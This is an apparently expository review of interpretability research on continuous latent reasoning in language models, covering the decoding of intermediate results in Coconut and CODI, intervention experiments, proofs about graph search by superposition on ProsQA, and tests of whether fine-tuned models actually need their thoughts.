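A transformer can use attention to look up any number in the question, so it doesn't need to copy an operand such as 22 into a thought. It does need to store an intermediate result such as 17, which appears nowhere in the text. Three of the four models store little besides results, so a search that also requires the operands will fail on them even if they solved the problem exactly as annotated.

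Coconut on GPT-2 may be the exception because of how it was trained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it with two thoughts for each written step, and in Carmen's problem each pair has one vector for the operands and one for the result. They trained the Llama version of Coconut with one thought per step, which leaves no spare vector for the operands. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same network both ways.

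Allowing question numbers also makes the test easier. For Ali's problem, the search has to find only 17 and 39 in the right order, plus an answer the model has already given. For a two-step problem, it has to find a single number. The 65–93% measures how often the chain of intermediate results is present, and the operations that link them come from the researcher's solution.

The search finds longer chains less often. With question numbers allowed, it succeeded on 99% of Coconut GPT-2's correct answers to two-step problems and 38% of those to five-step problems. For CODI on GPT-2, it succeeded on 85% and 20%. Some decline is inevitable, because a five-step solution has about four intermediate results to find and a two-step solution has one. But if the search missed each result only as often as it does in two-step problems, it would still find about 96% of the five-step solutions for Coconut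 and 52% for CODI. These estimates are rough because there are few correct answers to five-step problems, but the drop agrees with what Liang and Pan saw when they lengthened their synthetic chains.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined cases where Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly but the search failed. In a problem about crabs, the model skipped the step 36 + 40 = 76 and seems to have added 36, 40 and 46 at once, a valid solution that wasn't on the list. In another, the model represented 30% as 30, while the annotated solution used 30/100. In a third, the intermediate value 21 was missing, but the top tokens included 210 and 2100, which may be misreadings of 21. They conclude that the search gives a lower bound on how much is readable.

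The search can also find a solution that the model did not follow. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, evidently by adding the 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The search still found the correct solution, because 40 and 100 were readable in the thoughts and 60 was the sixth-ranked token at the answer.

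### Building a solution without a known one

The second algorithm, forward chaining, works from the first vector to the last and doesn't need the annotated solution. At each vector it takes the highest-ranked whole number and treats it as the result of a step. It then lists every way to make that number with two or three operands and the four arithmetic operations. The operands can come from the question, from the results at earlier vectors, or from the top-ranked numbers at the vector one position back for Coconut and two back for CODI.

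For Ali's problem, the first vector of the Llama CODI model shows no number. The second shows 39, which the algorithm can't build from the numbers available so far. The third shows 17, and there are two ways to get it: 5 + 22 − 10 or 22 − 5. To choose between them, the algorithm changes one number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the third vector's top number changes as the candidate predicts. It does this three times for each candidate:

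| Candidate step | Change to the question | Predicted | Decoded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | pass |
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | fail |
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | fail |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | pass |
| 22 − 5 | 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 | pass |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | pass |

So 22 − 5 passes all three checks. At the fifth vector, 22 + 17 = 39 also passes all three, and at the answer, 39 × 10 = 390 passes two. The algorithm then works backward from the answer, collecting the steps that feed into it, which here gives the annotated solution. A solution is verified only if every step passes, so this one is verified if each step must pass one or two of the three checks, but not if it must pass all three.

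Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this algorithm on 460 test problems in which the numbers are all different and each is a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, it produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step needed one pass, 84% when it needed two and 67% when it needed three. The 67% is the safer figure, because one pass is a weak requirement. Even the wrong step 5 + 22 − 10 got one pass, so an algorithm that required only one and tried that step first would have accepted it. CODI's rates on GPT-2 and Llama differed by at most eight points, but Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2.

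The check changes the question but not the vectors. It shows that the number at the fifth vector depends on 22 and 5 as 22 + 17 would, but 22 + 22 − 5 depends on them in the same way. The model may well have used something like the latter, because its second vector already shows 39, before 17 appears at the third. In all four edited versions of the question above, the second and fifth vectors have the same top number. When 5 becomes 6, that number is 40 at both, although the third vector correctly shows 16 and the total should be 38. The model then answers 400. The fifth vector therefore seems to repeat an early estimate of the total, and the model probably did not work in the order given by the verified solution. Overwriting the 17 at the third vector and watching the fifth would settle whether the fifth depends on it.

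Forward chaining also requires problems in which each step is an exact function of its operands and depends on at least one number in the question that the researcher can change. The possible operations must be few and known, and the intermediate results must be distinct single tokens. A logic puzzle whose steps all end in "true" or "false" doesn't qualify, because several steps would have the same predicted reading.

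### Why wrong answers are harder to read

Backtracking found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the search requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answered correctly, but it was true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The search could not succeed on the rest, whatever their thoughts contained. Where it did succeed, the correct solution was usually present but ranked below a wrong one, as in the Bailey example.

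Forward chaining was built because wrong answers often have no matching annotated solution, but it also did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that models skip steps when they go wrong, which leaves fewer steps to find. Another reason is that forward chaining can describe only correct arithmetic. If a model miscalculates 22 + 16 as 40, no true equation links the numbers, so the algorithm either finds nothing or picks a combination that matches by chance and then fails the checks. The checks also require the model to calculate correctly on the edited questions, which is less likely if it got the original wrong.

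Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose using the gap by treating a readable solution as a sign that the answer is correct. A monitor built on this would flag answers for which it finds no readable solution, so it would provide the least information about why those answers went wrong.

### How one vector depends on another

Forward chaining leaves open whether a later thought depends on an earlier one. Intervening on the vectors tests this. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues zeroed single thoughts in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. In several of these models, zeroing a middle thought changed the most answers. Zeroing generally changed a larger share of answers in Coconut than in CODI on the same network. On the Llama version of CODI, Li and colleagues also tried five other replacements, including averages and added noise. The size of the effect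 changed, but the ranking of the positions stayed much the same.

To see how disturbing one thought affects later ones, they zeroed thought t, stopped the model after a later thought s, and fed it the correct answer token by token. They compared its predictions for those tokens with those from an undisturbed run, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The influence of t on s is the average of this divergence over all problems. Six thoughts give 15 such pairs.

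They did the same for models that write out their reasoning, dividing the text into at most six steps. In every network, at least 60% of the influence ran between neighboring steps. With six steps, five of the 15 pairs are neighbors, so they would get a third of the influence if it were spread evenly. In the continuous-thought models, neighbors got a markedly smaller share than in written reasoning, and much of the influence skipped over intermediate thoughts. In Coconut it often ran from an early thought straight to the last.

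The comparison is slightly uneven because a written step has many tokens and Li and colleagues altered the state at only the last one, so the others could still pass on the step's content. The skips also don't make the thoughts harder to interpret. In Carmen's problem, the sudoku time doesn't depend on the crossword time, but the final sum includes both, so a model that solves it correctly must pass the 30 over the vectors that deal with the 40. CODI stores its results at every second vector, which would produce skips of two even in a strict chain. These are reasons to expect skips on GSM8k, but Li and colleagues did not match the influences to the numbers in the vectors, so nobody knows how many of the skips an annotated solution would explain.

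Li and colleagues also stopped the models early and recorded the first thought after which each one could answer correctly. On CommonsenseQA, most of the eventual successes came within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8k the number of successes often kept growing up to the sixth. The measure counts a problem as solved from the first success, even if the model's answer is wrong after a later thought, so the count can never fall, and some of the growth reflects extra attempts.

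In their last experiment, Li and colleagues tested when a model settles on an answer. They sampled many runs on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, kept the questions that drew both answers, and measured the support for "yes" and "no" at each thought. When they scored the two answers with the model's own output probabilities, one answer dominated from the start. A probe on the thoughts gave both answers substantial support until the last thought. They infer that the vectors keep the alternative available after the output probabilities favor one answer.

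Li and colleagues use the smaller of the two probabilities as their score, which is highest when both are 50%. A probe that has learned nothing also gives 50% to each, so a high score could mean that the vector holds both answers or that it holds no information about the answer. The second is a real possibility in the standard designs, because the thoughts involve no random choice. Unless they introduced randomness there, two runs on the same question that end in "yes" and "no" share the same thoughts, and no probe could tell them apart.

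### Edits that raise accuracy

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, interpret the thoughts, design edits based on what they find, and count the resulting gains in accuracy as evidence for the interpretation. They use Coconut and CODI versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, again with six thoughts. These models are larger than most in this field.

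They first compared the thoughts with the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning. After a learned linear map, the thoughts pointed in similar directions to the states at the end of the corresponding written steps, and the lens's top token matched the written step in 38% of cases. They also trained a small network to assign each state an "energy" that falls from the question to the answer. The energy fell at every step in 99% of cases, which they interpreted as a structured descent towards the solution. But the training rewarded this pattern, and the network could produce it by recognizing each vector's position.

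Their main causal claim is that the early thoughts are hubs with outsized control over the answer. These are the interventions behind it:

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
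| Move an early thought one step towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Copy in all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |

Removing every thought changes only 10.7% of answers, so the thoughts have little control over the answers to begin with. Keeping the first thought reduces that figure by two points. An even split among six thoughts would give each of them 1.8 points, so these results don't show that the first thought is a hub. The small edits change more than twice as many answers as deleting all the thoughts does. Editing an early vector is clearly an effective way to change the model's answers, but that doesn't show that the model normally stores something decisive there.

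Chang and colleagues also conclude from the last row that thoughts carry a transferable plan. They report that 48.3% of the transplants moved the answer toward the problem the thoughts came from, against 30.0% for transplanted written reasoning. If these are shares of the changed answers, they amount to about 1.2% of all problems for thoughts and about 28% for written reasoning, which changed 95% of answers when transplanted. If they are shares of all problems, 48.3% is close to what a coin toss would produce. Aswal and colleagues had far clearer results from copying thoughts between problems in small CODI models, which may be because those models relied more on their thoughts.

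Five kinds of edit follow from these findings, all without further training. One uses the linear map to move the last thoughts towards the matching written states. Two change the second thought, the supposed hub, either by turning it towards a vector from a similar training problem or by taking one gradient step that makes the correct answer more likely. The other two move hidden states towards the model's own word vectors or towards lower energy.

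Chang and colleagues tested all five on both kinds of model, three networks and four sets of questions: GSM8k, the harder GSM-Hard, SVAMP and StrategyQA. Accuracy rose in all 120 combinations, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The gradient edit in Coconut on Qwen3-8B produced the largest gain on GSM8k, from 50.4% to 52.2%. GSM8k has 1,319 test problems, so one point is about 13 problems.

If the edits did nothing, about half of the changes should have been losses, so 120 gains can't be chance alone. But the report has no error bars. Chang and colleagues tuned the strength of each edit on Coconut with Qwen3-8B, using what they describe as a separate validation set. However, the validation scores for the unedited model and all five edits are identical, to the decimal, to the GSM8k test scores in the main results, so they are probably the same measurements. The same settings also gave gains on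 the other models and datasets, which is better evidence that the edits have an effect.

The gains alone do not confirm the interpretation. The five edits rest on different ideas about what the vectors contain, yet all help by about the same amount. If the gains came from correcting the meaning of a thought, an edit based on a true account should help more than one based on a false account. The similar gains suggest a common cause that has little to do with meaning, such as pulling unusual vectors back towards a range that the later layers handle well. Two of the edits also have a more direct explanation. One turns a thought towards a vector from a similar solved problem, which brings in information from that problem. The other takes a step computed from the correct answer to a test question, which would raise accuracy whatever the vector meant.

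Chang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by, for example, applying a random edit of the same size or applying the "hub" edits to the fifth thought, but they reported no such control. An edit that makes the model wrong in a predicted way would be even more informative. In the Llama experiments on stored results, replacing one partial result with another changed many answers to the number that the new value implied. A net gain of 13 problems in 1,319 doesn't test a prediction about any particular answer, and the edit could even have broken more than 13 answers that were previously correct.

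## Several candidate paths held in one vector

The arithmetic problems discussed so far each have one line of reasoning, or a few equivalent ones. In a search problem, several next steps look equally good, but only some lead to the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one and may reach a dead end. A vector can hold several of these steps at once, in superposition. Most of the evidence that continuous thoughts do this comes from a single family of puzzles.

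### ProsQA and Coconut's search tree

Hao and colleagues introduced the puzzles, called ProsQA, together with Coconut. Each puzzle consists of statements about invented categories, and the task is to decide which of two categories someone belongs to. One example has 23 statements, including "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The statements form a graph in which each person or category is a node and each statement is an edge, an arrow from one node to another. Following the arrows from Tom leads to exactly one of the two candidates. On average, a puzzle has 23 nodes and 36 edges, and the shortest path to the answer is 3.8 edges long.

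Tom is also a dumpus, which leads nowhere, and a terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus. Breadth-first search follows all these branches together. It first lists every node one step from Tom (terpus and dumpus). The second step adds every new node two steps away (fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus), which together form the frontier, and the third step finds lempus.

A GPT-2 model trained with Coconut answered 97.0% of these puzzles correctly, compared with 77.5% for one that writes out its reasoning and 76.7% for one that answers immediately. Guessing would give 50%. The written-reasoning model often invented a statement or followed a valid route to a node the question hadn't asked about. But a model trained on Coconut's curriculum with identical pause tokens in place of the thoughts reached 96.6%, so the high accuracy is not evidence that the vectors encode a search.

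To look for these candidate paths, Hao and colleagues forced the model back into text and calculated the probability of each category name. They multiplied the probabilities of the name's tokens, since GPT-2 splits a name like "lempus" into several. In one puzzle about Alex, the possible first steps were lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus and not from lempus. A model that had kept only lempus after one thought could not have reached rorpus, so Hao and colleagues describe the process as a breadth-first search and the probabilities as the model's estimate of how promising each node is.

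Two patterns across the test set support their description. The model spread its probability over several candidates after one thought, and the spread narrowed after two. The model also separated right nodes from wrong ones more sharply near the end of a branch, where less of the graph remains to explore. Hao and colleagues suggest that delaying a choice helps because early nodes are the hardest to judge.

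These readings are weaker evidence for a parallel search than they look. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut's staged training already teaches the model to continue in text after its thoughts, so its ability to do so is unsurprising. They also note that the first thought generally puts most of its probability on one candidate, with some on the second and third, which could be ordinary uncertainty about the next word. The switch from lempus to rorpus isn't conclusive either, because the model can attend to the whole puzzle again while it computes the second thought. It could find rorpus then without having stored grimpus in the first. Showing a parallel search requires finding the branches in the vector itself and explaining how the next step extends all of them.

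### A network that follows every branch

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out weights for a small transformer that does this. Their version of the task lists the edges of a graph, then names two candidate nodes and a root, the node where the search starts. Each node v has its own token with an embedding u(v). They prove that a two-layer transformer can produce thoughts of the form

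t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v), summed over all nodes v in V(c),

where V(c) is the set of nodes that the root can reach within c steps and |V(c)| is the number of nodes in it. Dividing by the square root gives the vector a length of 1.

The proof assumes that the embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two different embeddings have a dot product of 0. The dot product, used here to measure similarity, multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The dot product of a thought and a node's embedding is therefore 1/√|V(c)| if the node is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

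Take a graph with edges r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d, in which r is the root, and add a node e that r can't reach. The similarity of each node to each thought is:

| Node | Start | Thought 1 | Thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| a, b | 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| c, d | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets from one column to the next in three steps. Each edge in the prompt consists of three tokens, which are the source node, the target node and a marker that closes the edge. In the first layer, each marker copies the names of its source and target into two separate parts of its own vector, so the marker for a→c stores both a and c.

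In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the source name at every marker. The dot product is positive if the thought contains that source and zero if it doesn't. With a large enough scaling factor, attention goes almost entirely to the matching edges, in equal shares, and adds their target names to the thought. When the network computes thought 2, the current thought contains r, a and b, so all four edges match and each gets a quarter of the attention. A marker's vector holds three names and has length 1, so each name has weight 0.58, and each target adds a quarter of that, or 0.14. The sum is now 0.58 for r, 0.72 each for a and b, and 0.14 each for c and d.

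These weights are uneven, and they also contain noise because softmax never gives any position zero attention. The feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, corrects both problems. It measures how much of each token the vector contains, sets every amount above a threshold to 1 and every smaller amount to 0, and adds up the embeddings of the tokens set to 1. For a graph of n nodes the threshold is 1/(4n), or about 0.04 here, so c and d are well above it. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives all five reachable nodes a weight of 0.45.

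After the last thought, an answer marker combines that thought with the two candidates. Every node in the thought counts once and each candidate counts once more, so only the reachable candidate counts twice. If the candidates are d and e, the scores after two thoughts are 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 for d and 0.32 for each of the others, including e, so the network answers d.

### What the proof assumes

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem is that the same weights solve every directed graph up to a chosen size, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the largest number of steps between any node and a node it can reach). Extra thoughts do no harm, because the set of reached nodes stops growing once it contains every node the root can reach. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that writes out its reasoning needs a number of steps proportional to n², but nobody has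 proved that written reasoning needs that many.

The theorem concerns what weights could do, under several conditions that are far from a real language model. Exactly one candidate must be reachable, the input can't exceed a fixed length, and the feed-forward layer uses a hard threshold that ordinary networks only approximate. The most demanding condition is that the embeddings must be orthonormal. A 768-dimensional space holds at most 768 mutually orthogonal vectors, so the network's width must grow in proportion to its vocabulary. The proof also sets aside two more parts of each vector for the copied names. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the construction would need more than 150,000 numbers per vector instead of 768.

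Zhu and colleagues note that nearly orthogonal directions could pack the same content into less space. As a rough estimate, two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. A thought that holds 20 nodes has a similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22, to each of them, so the nodes would still stand out clearly from a typical absent word. With several hundred nodes, the two similarities would be about equal. In real models, related words tend to have similar embeddings, so confusion would probably start with fewer nodes.

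Xu and Sato's more general proof about latent reasoning has a similar limitation. Their network's parameter count grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and they allow a different network for each input length. They compare the width of the vectors to the number of processors in a parallel computer. In both proofs, a continuous thought saves steps because the vector is wide enough to do more in each step.

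### A trained model compared with the construction

To test whether training leads to anything similar, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch, with 768-dimensional vectors and eight attention heads. They used Coconut's staged curriculum on 14,785 ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. Each node had its own token, so the network didn't have to assemble names from fragments as GPT-2 does.

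The model answered almost every test puzzle correctly. Two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning or answered at once got about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. Inside the network, the first layer copied the source and target of each edge to its marker, as in the construction. For the second layer, Zhu and colleagues added up the attention that each edge received, over all heads, while the model generated each thought. They also measured the similarity between each thought and the embedding of each node. The similarities below are averages over three training runs:

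| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention to edges that start from** | | | | |
| unreachable nodes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| reachable nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| frontier nodes, edge on the solution route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| **Similarity to** | | | | |
| unreachable nodes | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
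| reachable nodes | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| frontier nodes | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| frontier nodes on the solution route | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The reachable nodes include the frontier nodes, which include those on the solution route. Unreachable nodes stay close to zero throughout, as the construction requires, and the three runs gave similar numbers. The model attends to many branches at once and adds the results to the next thought.

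The trained vectors also differ from the construction in how they weight nodes, which matters for decoding. The construction gives the same weight to every node the root can reach, while the trained model gives frontier nodes more weight than nodes from earlier steps, so each thought mainly stores the latest nodes. By the fourth thought, the node on the solution route has a similarity of 9.35, against 2.23 for the frontier as a whole, so the vector comes close to encoding a single answer.

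Attention also varied widely around these averages. At the second thought, attention to edges from reachable nodes averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so many of these edges received very little. The averages therefore don't show how often someone could recover the exact set of nodes for a single puzzle. They also come from a small network trained from scratch, whereas *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that removing the thoughts from fine-tuned pretrained models changes their predictions on ProsQA by at most 1.0%.

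To test whether the preference for the solution route came from the training data, which always show that route, Zhu and colleagues trained a second version in which the target at stage i was a random node exactly i steps from the root. This version also almost always answered correctly, and its thoughts favored frontier and solution nodes in much the same way. One possible reason is that the final stage still trains the model on the correct answer, and the learning signal from the answer passes back through all the thoughts.

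### Why training on one route keeps the others

The standard version is trained on a single route through each graph, yet it learns to spread its weight over branches that the route never visits. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simplified model of the training process.

In their account, the state that becomes thought c + 1 is the one from which, at an earlier training stage, the model had to name the next node on the route. They assume that the first layer already copies the names of the nodes and that earlier thoughts are already correct. They also simplify the second layer until a single number, μ, describes it. The value of μ is the strength with which a node in the current thought attends to the edges that start from it. If λ(v) is the weight of node v in the current thought (zero for nodes not in it), the next thought gives v the weight

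β(v) = λ(v) + μ · Σ λ(u), summed over all edges u→v.

For any positive μ, the next thought includes every newly reachable node, but a node with two incoming edges gets twice the weight of a node with one.

Suppose the earlier example has an additional edge b→c. Thought 1 holds r, a and b at 0.58 each. Node c now has two incoming edges and gets 1.15μ, while d gets 0.58μ. Softmax turns these weights into probabilities, so the ratio of c's probability to d's grows exponentially with μ. Node c is 1.8 times as likely as d at μ = 1 and more than 300 times as likely at μ = 10.

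If the training route is r→b→d, a very large μ gives a high loss because nearly all the probability goes to c, which is wrong. A μ of zero also gives a high loss, because the model then treats d like the unreachable e. Training raises μ from zero until these two effects balance. For this graph, the equations of Zhu and colleagues put the balance at μ ≈ 0.89, where the weights are 1.09 for a and b, 1.02 for c, 0.58 for r, 0.51 for d and 0 for e. The thought gives positive weight to every reachable node and none to the unreachable one, although training never rewarded the model for c.

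In general, μ changes until the number of edges that lead to the correct node from nodes already in the thought equals the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the correct node has the highest such number in the graph, the two can't be equal and μ keeps growing. It also keeps growing if training accepts any reachable node as correct, because picking c is then as good as picking d. A model trained on one route per puzzle can therefore end up with a more even spread than one rewarded for any reachable node.

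In this account, a continuous thought is a model's distribution over next steps when it can't yet tell which one is right. A model reasoning in text has to sample one node from that distribution and loses the rest, but if it feeds the vector back instead, the next step extends every node. The spread over next steps that Hao and colleagues measured could thus be both ordinary uncertainty about the next word and a search frontier, though it becomes a search only if the next step uses all of it.

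The proof covers one graph at a time, with its node labels shuffled, whereas real training mixes graphs where the correct node has the most incoming edges with graphs where it doesn't. The proof also replaces softmax attention with a simpler linear form. To test the prediction, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model that reached 96.2% on test puzzles, and tracked how much more strongly it attended to frontier edges than to others. They measured this before the softmax, so the scale differs from that of μ. During the first stage, the difference rose, then leveled off near 60 after about 125 passes through the data. In a version trained to accept any frontier node, the difference was still rising after 150 passes. That version scored 99.0%, so a bounded μ isn't necessary for good answers on these puzzles.

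The model needed far less training to extend the search to a second thought. It showed the same preference for frontier edges at the third and fourth thoughts before it had trained with more than two thoughts. This suggests that it had learned a general operation for extending a set of nodes and could reuse it at each step.

The result is sensitive to network size and training settings. In a separate comparison, the default network scored 98.8%, but halving its width to 384 cut accuracy to 62.0%, and using 12 layers cut it to 67.4%. The 12-layer network reached 99.6% with a longer first stage and a lower learning rate, so its depth made training harder but did not prevent high accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found the same split between layers in a four-layer network, with copying in the first layer and a weighted set of reachable nodes from the second layer onwards.

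### What a reader of the vector gets

Decoding such a thought gives a list of nodes with a weight for each, but not the paths the search took to reach them. If the example graph had edges a→d and b→c in place of a→c and b→d, the construction would produce the same two thoughts. Thought 2 would still contain r, a, b, c and d at 0.45 each, so one could not tell from it whether the route to d runs through a or b.

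A reader who also has the prompt can often recover the routes. Node d is in thought 2 but not in thought 1, so its parent must be a node in thought 1, and the prompt's list of edges shows that this parent is b. If the list also included the edge b→c, c would have two possible parents, and the thoughts would fit either one equally well. In the trained model, older nodes fade from later thoughts, so a reader needs the whole sequence of thoughts, not just the last one. The method also fails if the edges come from the model's weights instead of the prompt, because the reader then has no list to check against.

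Candidates can also be easier to find by rank than by probability. In the construction, each node in thought 1 has a similarity of only 0.58. With a vocabulary of 50,257 words, the logit lens would give each of them a probability of about 0.004%, compared with 0.002% for any other word. The right nodes would rank at the top, but someone who looked only for high probabilities would miss them. The trained model's thoughts are easier to read because their similarities to frontier nodes are several times larger.

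A node's presence at a thought position doesn't always mean that the search reached it. Zhu and colleagues examined how their models compare the two candidates at the end, and found three different routes for the information across settings and training runs. In one, the thought positions copy both candidates from the question in the first layer, and the answer marker gets them from there. After the first layer, those positions therefore contain the unreachable candidate as well as the reachable one.

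The construction's thoughts depend only on the graph and the root, so they would be the same whichever two candidates the question named. The network uses the candidates only when it answers. The trained model favors the solution route, which suggests that its thoughts do depend on the destination. But ProsQA's graphs are built so that new edges tend to start from deeper nodes, so a model might learn which branches usually lead to a solution without checking the candidates. An experiment could test this by changing the candidates on a fixed graph and measuring whether the weights in its thoughts change.

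## Whether trained models use those parallel paths

The two-layer network that follows many branches at once was trained from random weights on these puzzles alone. Hao and colleagues made their search-tree claim about a GPT-2 model that could already write English before it was trained on ProsQA. Such fine-tuned models are closer to the systems people use, and two research groups have since tested whether they need their continuous thoughts to solve the puzzles.

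### Cutting the thoughts short

Dilgren and Wiegreffe took models with six thoughts and inserted the marker that ends the reasoning after zero to five of them, which forces an answer. For each problem they recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer matched the one it gives after all six and stopped changing. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table gives the average share of the thoughts, or of the written steps, that the models needed:

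| Network and problems | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, ProntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Coconut on GPT-2 gives the same answer to every ProsQA puzzle with no thoughts as it does with six, and 98.0% of those answers are correct. If the thoughts did the searching, the model would have to guess without them. On GSM8k the models do need some of their thoughts, though Coconut on Llama needs little more than one of the six on average. This measure checks only whether a model's answer changes, so a wrong answer that never changes counts as needing no thoughts. The GSM8k figures are therefore hard to interpret, because Coconut on Llama gets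 only 35.7% of those problems right. The ProsQA result is hardly affected.

If the thoughts aren't needed, Coconut's lead on ProsQA must come from somewhere else. A GPT-2 that learned only from questions and answers scored 76.0%, which is 22 points below Coconut. But Coconut also learns from worked solutions in the early stages of its curriculum, and the GPT-2 version went through the data twice as many times. To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same control as the December 2025 project on the Llama CODI model, a single network trained to answer in all three modes. These are the accuracies on ProsQA:

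| Method and network | Separate networks, answer at once | Separate networks, thoughts | Single network, answer at once | Single network, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, Llama | 87.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CODI, Llama | 87.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

Almost all of the advantage disappears. Training on written solutions evidently teaches a network to answer these puzzles immediately, and the thoughts add nothing.

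The control gives mixed results on GSM8k. Thoughts changed accuracy by −0.3 points for Coconut on GPT-2, +0.9 for Coconut on Llama, +5.9 for CODI on GPT-2 and −2.4 for CODI on Llama. The last figure conflicts with the gain of about five points that the earlier project measured for CODI on the same Llama network. With only one reported accuracy per setting, it's hard to conclude more than that the benefit on arithmetic is small enough for training details to reverse it. Written reasoning beat thoughts in all four cases, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

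### What the thoughts of fine-tuned models point to

*The Illusion of Superposition?* reached the same result for ProsQA with a different test, which removed the thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers the model gave a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without its thoughts. Among three models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the largest drop was from 93.3% to 92.3%.

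Accuracy can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The 99.0% matches the accuracy on the 300 validation puzzles, but on the 500 test puzzles GPT-2 got 17 right only when it had its thoughts. So the thoughts may matter for a few percent of puzzles, and those are the puzzles where a search should be visible.

To look for a frontier, the researchers applied the logit lens to each thought and sorted the named categories into four groups. For example, if every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, the question might be whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. At the first step, "wug" is the correct next node, "zug" is a wrong neighbor, "blicket" is the target, and everything else is "other". A model that writes out its reasoning gave most of its probability to the correct next node in the early steps and to the target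 only in the last step. In Coconut on GPT-2, the target dominated at every position. In the 17 puzzles where the thoughts mattered, about 70% of the probability went to "other" and 25 to 35% to the target, which doesn't look like a frontier either.

On ProntoQA, where the answer is "true" or "false", the model already assigned about 93% of the probability to the correct label before its first latent thought. That share dropped to around 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards.

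These readings seem to contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who found several candidate first steps after one thought. The difference probably comes from the method. Hao and colleagues forced the model back into text, and the model may have worked out the next steps only then. The lens reads the thought itself, where the intermediate candidates were mostly missing.

### Searching while reading, or following a cue

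Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that even if the model doesn't search in its thoughts, some form of search could take place while it processes the prompt. In the two-layer construction, each pass through the network follows one more edge, so longer routes need more thoughts. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so if one layer copied the names to the edges, each later layer could in principle follow another edge in the same pass. That would be enough for ProsQA, where no route has more than six edges.

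*The Illusion of Superposition?* describes the early answer as a shortcut that the model then copies through its thoughts. But a network that computed every reachable node in one pass, and then chose between the two candidates, would produce the same readings. According to its limitations section, the paper's tests don't cover reasoning steps that a model has learned to carry out internally. If the search happens internally, the frontier would be in the middle layers at the positions of the question, and decoding only the thoughts would miss it.

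Or the model may not search at all, because the data contain an easier cue. Zhang and colleagues planted such cues to test whether a Llama 3 8B trained with Coconut would use them. In one experiment they altered the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, and left the test questions balanced. Accuracy dropped slightly, and the share of wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%.

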